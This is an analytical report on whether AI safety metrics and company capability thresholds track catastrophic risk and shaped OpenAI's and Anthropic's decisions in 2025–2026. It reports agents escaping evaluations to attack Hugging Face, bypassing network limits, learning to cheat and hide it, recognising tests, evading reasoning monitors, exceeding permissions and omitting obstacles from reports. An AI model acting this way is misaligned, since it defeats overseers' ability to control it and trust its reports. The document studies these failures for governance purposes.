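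*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), calls such estimates "pseudo-quantification". Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that if the forecasts can't be trusted, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. He thinks governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

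Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is 3.7%, even though two of the three figures are 1% or lower. A government trying to minimise expected deaths should still use the average, because most of the expected deaths come from the 10% case. But with a spread this wide, finding out which figure is right could be worth much more than a better estimate of how often agents escape.

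### No outcomes to check against

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats Anthropic's first scaling policy as a measurement model, which estimates something unobservable from observable evidence. The policy used test results and other evidence to sort AI models into safety levels, which represented the unobservable risk of catastrophe. Social scientists judge a measurement model by its reliability (whether different assessors get the same answer) and its validity (whether the answer reflects what they want to measure).

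A company could check reliability by having two teams grade the same AI model. Checking validity, meaning whether the grade predicts catastrophe, is much harder. A court that scores people's risk of reoffending can later find out who reoffended, and reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves even though meltdowns are rare. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) notes that a catastrophic loss of control of AI has never happened, that there is no established way to break the path to one into measurable steps, and that tests of models' tendencies are still too immature to supply reliable numbers.

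Defenders can answer that people can check the earlier links in the chain without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, Huang and colleagues' behavioural score correlated at 0.84 with staged failures, and a company can test its monitoring with staged escapes. These checks are valuable, but they provide very little evidence about the step from an escape to a catastrophe, where the two analysts differed by a factor of 50.

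In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. It asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. By the end, the median worried participant put that chance at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

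One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 of 20 percentage points.

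This figure is less damning than it looks because, as the researchers note, the groups would probably disagree less already if a single question could settle the matter. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI had caused the catastrophe, which is a lot to learn from one near-term indicator. But much of the disagreement was about later steps that a capability test in 2030 can't show much about, such as whether AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

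### Dangers that nobody listed

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five company frameworks published by early 2025. MIRI published it as the personal views of its authors, who believe superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that belief.

One objection is that companies list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if the list were complete. For example, Google defined its thresholds by the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A path that nobody foresaw has no threshold, so a model can follow it without triggering any response. A longer list might not help, because several different abilities could each be enough for the same disaster. Collman and colleagues think that practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, and a talent for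 planning and delegating could each enable someone to engineer a pathogen. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology would miss a model with either of the other abilities.

The gaps could also matter more than their size suggests. If a company's defences cover 99% of the ways its systems could cause harm, they will prevent about 99% of random accidents. But a system that searches for weaknesses will look for the remaining 1%, and the defences may then do almost nothing to stop it.

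Collman and colleagues also criticise companies for treating a test result as if it were the model's ability. A company may promise safeguards for every model that reaches a threshold, but it can only apply them to models it believes have reached it. None of the five frameworks estimated how often the tests would miss a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues suspect this omission is deliberate, because an honest estimate of total risk could scare off investors and prompt governments to intervene.

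Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, including risks they haven't identified, along with the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the remaining risk they will accept. Some of these numbers would be guesses, and AI as Normal Technology objects to that. Collman and colleagues reply that a very uncertain estimate is an honest description of a poorly understood risk, and that others could at least criticise it. This seems right for a company deciding whether to build a model, since it accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down. Such estimates are a weaker basis for regulation, because a regulator would have to choose between competing guesses.

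Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the texts that Collman and colleagues reviewed, and OpenAI now treats test results as lower bounds. But none of the three has published an estimate of the risk from dangers it hasn't thought of.

The most promising answer to this problem is to measure a state that many paths to harm share. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, company frameworks already had thresholds for hacking ability, but these were mostly about criminals misusing a released model. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation to find out how they were being graded. A count of unauthorised break-ins would have included the attack whatever the agents' motive, but only after it had happened.

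### Capability without likelihood or severity

A developer can foresee a dangerous ability and measure it accurately, yet still not know the risk. Like Koessler and colleagues, Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible, not how likely or severe it is. They add that this makes it hard for a company to justify choosing one set of safeguards for an ability over a stricter one.

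For example, suppose a model is very good at hacking and 1 user in a million would use it for a serious attack. There would almost certainly be no attackers if the company gave it to 50 testers, but about 50 attackers if it gave it to 50 million people, even though the model's score is the same.

Ziosi and colleagues add that most tests examine one model alone, although people increasingly use AI systems in complicated settings with many interacting agents. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not show up in a capability test. Companies also rarely explain how they combine separate risks, so it isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should stop the release of a model that does well on all the others.

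Developers respond that they consider likelihood in the review after a model crosses a threshold. They can also point out, as Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge, that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A capability threshold avoids this problem as long as readers don't mistake it for a level of risk, which is easy to do when a company calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical".

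### Failures outside the model

Carlucci and colleagues looked for dangers that no test of a model would reveal. They studied a hypothetical but typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a company could lose control simply by being too slow.

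One of their methods, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), describes an organisation as layers of controllers. Each controller instructs the layer below and gets information back, and analysts look for ways an instruction could be unsafe. In one case, the safety team orders an agent to be shut down after it has done damage. The warning may have reached the team late, or the team may have understood the danger but had to wait for approval. An analysis that looks only for broken parts could miss this problem, because the off switch works and everyone makes the right decision.

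Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) starts from the assumption that everyone is doing their job reasonably well. It describes work as a set of linked activities, each of which varies a little from day to day, and looks for harmful combinations of that variation. Carlucci and colleagues found four:

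- *Drift.* Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never catch anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. The same pressures act on all the safeguards, so they weaken together.
- *Model replacement.* A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- *Saturation.* The agent writes so much of the code, tests and documentation that its own earlier work becomes the standard for judging its later work.
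- *Anchored review.* A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and confirms what the agent meant to do instead of checking the code independently.

A third method, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), examines plans on paper. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to published frameworks, laws and related documents. They found that the documents describe several important tasks without specifying who does them, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a system. The documents identify someone who can expand the use of a model early, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

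Carlucci and colleagues didn't confirm that any of these problems occur in practice, and they acknowledge that other analysts could reach different results from the same documents. They also used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and didn't rank the problems by importance. At least one of their assumptions, that monitoring happens after an agent's session, may already be out of date, because Anthropic's automated monitor now checks actions before execution. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover a scheming AI.

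Defenders of intermediate metrics can turn these findings into more metrics. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to response, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Companies could start measuring these now, but these metrics would also have an unknown conditional probability, because nobody knows how much a longer response time, for example, raises the chance of catastrophe.

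### Tests that change what they measure

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. Collman and colleagues report that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it. Concealment could make a test miss exactly the models it is meant to catch. If a test detects 90% of dangerous models that don't hide their behaviour and none that do, its detection rate falls to 45% when half of them hide it, and the scores wouldn't show the drop.

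Tests can also make models look worse than they would be in ordinary use. The Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, notes that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power. Such tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, but developers can't assume that the results overstate the risk or that they understate it.

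Optimising for a metric can also stop it from tracking the risk. In the Breakthrough Journal's account of the attack, training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. Developers under pressure to show good results could do something similar, even without meaning to. If a company has 100 incidents a year and detects 80, training its models against those 80 might leave it with 100 incidents but only 40 detections, halving its published count without improving safety.

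There is much less evidence that companies deliberately manipulate their safety metrics, but they have the opportunity. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may try to game risk categories to avoid regulation. They also cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the outside assessor, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Independent assessors could check a company's incident count by staging incidents without warning its monitoring staff, though staged incidents may be easier to detect than real ones.

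### Sceptics of the chain

Some critics accept that agents misbehave but doubt that this leads to catastrophe. A September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology argues that safety researchers treat an escaped agent as inherently catastrophic because they assume an endless list of disasters could follow. The essay instead proposes identifying each possible disaster and building defences against it. It treats cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out on their own. On this view, the probability of catastrophe after an escape depends mostly on how well people have protected particular targets, and better defences could make it very small.

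The Breakthrough Journal's writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent years criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but they doubt stories in which AI systems themselves cause disaster. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compare the recent incidents to test flights that push prototype aircraft to their limits.

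The Breakthrough Journal's writers also criticise a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND of ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, but thought AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. This is a fair criticism of one scenario, but it is as much a reason to think RAND underestimated the nuclear danger as to think it overestimated the greenhouse gas danger.

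The comparison with test flights is weaker because engineers test prototypes away from the public, while the agents attacked real organisations. By its writers' own account, AI as Normal Technology was also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and it paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This matters because company precautions are one of the main reasons to expect an incident to stop well short of a catastrophe.

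Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) objects more generally that almost any precaution looks worthwhile once human extinction is a possible outcome, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The article cites as a model the physicists who calculated that an atomic explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. They are a good model of how to treat a frightening hypothesis, but their example doesn't favour the sceptics, because they satisfied themselves that the explosion was safe before the first test, whereas AI developers have carried on without a comparable calculation.

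*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that dangerous behaviour will become visible gradually, in which case counting incidents should give people plenty of warning. But Collman and colleagues think testers may have only a short time, or none, to detect a new ability before a model learns to hide it. If they are right, the metrics would be least useful in the cases they worry about most.

### Ranking options and triggering caution

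Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a metric can be useful even if people don't know the probability of catastrophe. If a safeguard halves the chance of escape and changes nothing else, it halves the risk from escapes, whether an escape leads to catastrophe 1% or 50% of the time. METR's survey gives this argument some support. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about how likely extreme events were, but both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed faster AI progress. They could therefore agree that an acceleration is a warning sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

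The argument works less well when the options differ in more than one way. Suppose an older model has a 2 in 1,000 chance of escaping, and an escape would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time. A newer model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, but it is more capable, and its escape would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time. The newer model is half as likely to escape, but its overall chance of causing a catastrophe this way is two and a half times as high. Companies often face this choice, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. A ranking by escape rate is much more reliable for comparing two safeguards on the same model than for comparing two generations of models. It does not help a company decide whether to spend money on preventing escapes or on preventing biological attacks.

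Whether a metric can justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. In the earlier example, the company has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an escape. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a precaution that halved the chance of escape would be worth about $50 million a year if 1% of escapes lead to catastrophe, and $2.5 billion a year if 50% do. Both analysts would support better monitoring that cost $20 million a year and reject a precaution that cost $5 billion a year. They would disagree about precautions that cost between $50 million and $2.5 billion a year, which could include a long delay to an important model.

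An imperfect metric can justify minor precautions even when people disagree about the danger, but it isn't enough to settle decisions that require major sacrifices. It also gives much stronger grounds for more caution than for less, because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is fairly good evidence that a model has them, while a low score could mean that the model is safe, that it hid its abilities, or that the testers looked for the wrong ones.

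## Whether crossing a threshold has changed what developers do

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is a good reason for caution, but it reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. Companies wrote their safety policies to decide in advance how they would respond to such scores. By the end of November 2026, there were enough results to compare the companies' promises with their decisions.

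| When | Result | Promised response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's biology tests are ambiguous | Stronger safeguards if a model crosses the threshold | Anthropic applies them anyway |
| February 2026 | Anthropic approaches its higher levels | Stricter safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic replaces the promise |
| February 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | OpenAI disputes that this applies |
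| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI pauses part of the work |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI releases it with limits |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra does worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | None published | OpenAI shelves it |
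| October 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.1 Terra Critical | As for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI releases it widely |
| November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement | Strong security | OpenAI releases it with extra monitoring |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's research pace doubles | Company safety plans and reports with outside review | Anthropic also delays its next model |

### Anthropic's rewrite

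In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards each time its models reached a new capability level, and to pause training if their abilities exceeded what it could control. The policy worked in its early stages. In May 2025, Anthropic wasn't sure whether its models had crossed the threshold for helping with biological and chemical weapons, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, at what it considers a reasonable cost.

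The same uncertainty made the thresholds less useful for persuading others. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result convinced few people.

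Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements at higher levels on its own. RAND describes its strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it dropped the promise to pause, separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and replaced many hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself on.

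Ambiguous results are a weak reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic handled one in 2025 by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. The decision rests mostly on Anthropic's collective-action argument that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will continue without it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release, and that a company judging its own argument can always find it convincing if it wants to enough. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to keep itself able to pause, so it may be unprepared if it ever decides to. These are fair criticisms, though the old policy had much the same weakness. Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, and did so before the most expensive promises came due.

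### OpenAI's safeguards before July

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company puts a model rated High in cybersecurity into large-scale internal use. In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if the model can also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it could do (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

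The wording gives some support to both sides, though the critics' reading is more natural. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger, but lists the safeguard without that condition.

OpenAI's defence didn't fit the July attack on Hugging Face, when its agents worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. It later reported that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, based on retrospective tests. If so, OpenAI had adequate protection but wasn't using it where the agents were running.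 Whether this broke the framework depends on whether an evaluation with about 1,200 agents counts as large-scale internal deployment.

Critics also argued that the agents had shown Critical ability and that this should have halted development. The agents had used previously unknown flaws to break into a real company without human guidance. But the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems, and Johnson conceded that this left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In August it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High.

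### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

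At this level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard and can end the halt by finishing it. The August announcement already listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet these controls. A significant amount of work was still paused on 18 August because engineers hadn't finished moving it to the new systems.

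By then, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The response took considerable resources, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

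It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't "a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its September account it described the two-week pause as a response to that incident. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents less than three weeks before the Astra result, and either event alone might have prompted the changes.

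On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged that all this evidence together fitted the written definition of Critical, and no single score decided the rating.

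OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after its first public warning. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a fifth as many attempts got past the model itself, and OpenAI had other filters in place. But OpenAI had only promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so no refusal rate would automatically have stopped the release.

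Monitoring had also become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI released Astra with those monitors as a second layer of protection, arguing that the model was better aligned overall.

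Outside evidence on that point was mixed. The UK's AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards before its release and published the findings 25 days after it. Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain, for example by slipping malicious code into a shared project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In OpenAI's own test, which tempted models to attack the systems around a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results could be accurate, because the temptations were different and Astra may have recognised the simulations. But the tests ranked the two models in opposite orders, so a safety decision could depend heavily on which test the company chose.

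### Two stops in September

OpenAI stopped work again after 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This incident, rather than a capability score, caused the halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models, which lasted 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

It also tested a rule OpenAI had published in August. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. If the alert had the highest priority, the pause came about two hours late. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which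 shortens the shutdown itself but not the time people take to decide on it.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, which didn't identify the evaluations.

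OpenAI doesn't appear to have based the decision on a published numerical threshold. Accounts of the decision mention no limit, and the framework's High and Critical levels concern dangerous abilities, not honesty or obedience. A Critical cyber rating wouldn't have blocked the release either, because OpenAI had just released a model with one. The decision seems to have been based on a comparison with the previous model and on judgement. Jain called it a "trade-off". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model gave up less often on hard tasks, and that OpenAI struggled to encourage this persistence without also encouraging the model to exceed its permissions.

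*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision, but Jackson thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors had a strong incentive to take advantage of the delay. A company under that pressure might decide differently next time, and since there is no published limit, it could do so without breaking a rule.

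### October and November

On 27 October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it cost half as much as the previous Terra model, and that OpenAI gave reading invoices as an example of a suitable job. GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical in November, was at least the third model with that rating. Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra, so its release was consistent with the framework. But within eight weeks, a Critical rating had gone from being a reason to stop and build safeguards to one that came with a standard set of them.

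GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had promised only strong security at that level, but it also expanded its monitoring and containment. thezvi praises the company for admitting the rating but doubts that the measures would be enough when they mattered most. The model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

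OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have cared more about GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its permissions. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't published its pass/fail criteria.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to a specific incident or concern. Crossing the threshold may have contributed, but his explanation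 doesn't show how much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had claimed in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A six-week delay is much milder than a pause, and Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he also called the delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic can accept that, it could probably also promise a delay of similar length when a model fails a test chosen in advance.

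Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at both think some unreleased models may never reach the public because they are harder to control.

### How far the thresholds bound anyone

The best evidence that thresholds can constrain a developer is Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards in 2025 and the part of OpenAI's August pause that concerned Astra. In both cases the company acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. Neither threshold permanently prevented a model's release, and the one model that OpenAI shelved had failed tests with no published limit. The most demanding promises were also the least durable. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before reaching the higher levels, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework soon after its first model approached Critical.

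The thresholds may still have made a difference. OpenAI had defined Critical more than a year before Astra, so it had to explain publicly why Astra might qualify and how it would respond. Without the definition, the same test results might have led to less caution or less disclosure. A handful of decisions can't show whether the thresholds changed what developers did, especially since a serious incident happened just before the most important one.

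An outside body could have checked some of these decisions. The definition of Critical was public, and AISI had access to Astra before its release. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI did not publish enough for outsiders to check its GPT-6.1 Astra decision, which would require the tests, the limits and the results. Anthropic plans to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone will judge that progress.

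OpenAI has proposed setting shared limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties currently can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

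Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei wants authorities to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets established companies write the rules. His objection applies much less to an assessor that can only rerun a company's tests and publish whether the company kept its promise. Developers could make such checks possible without a new law by publishing each test and its limit before they know how the next model scores.
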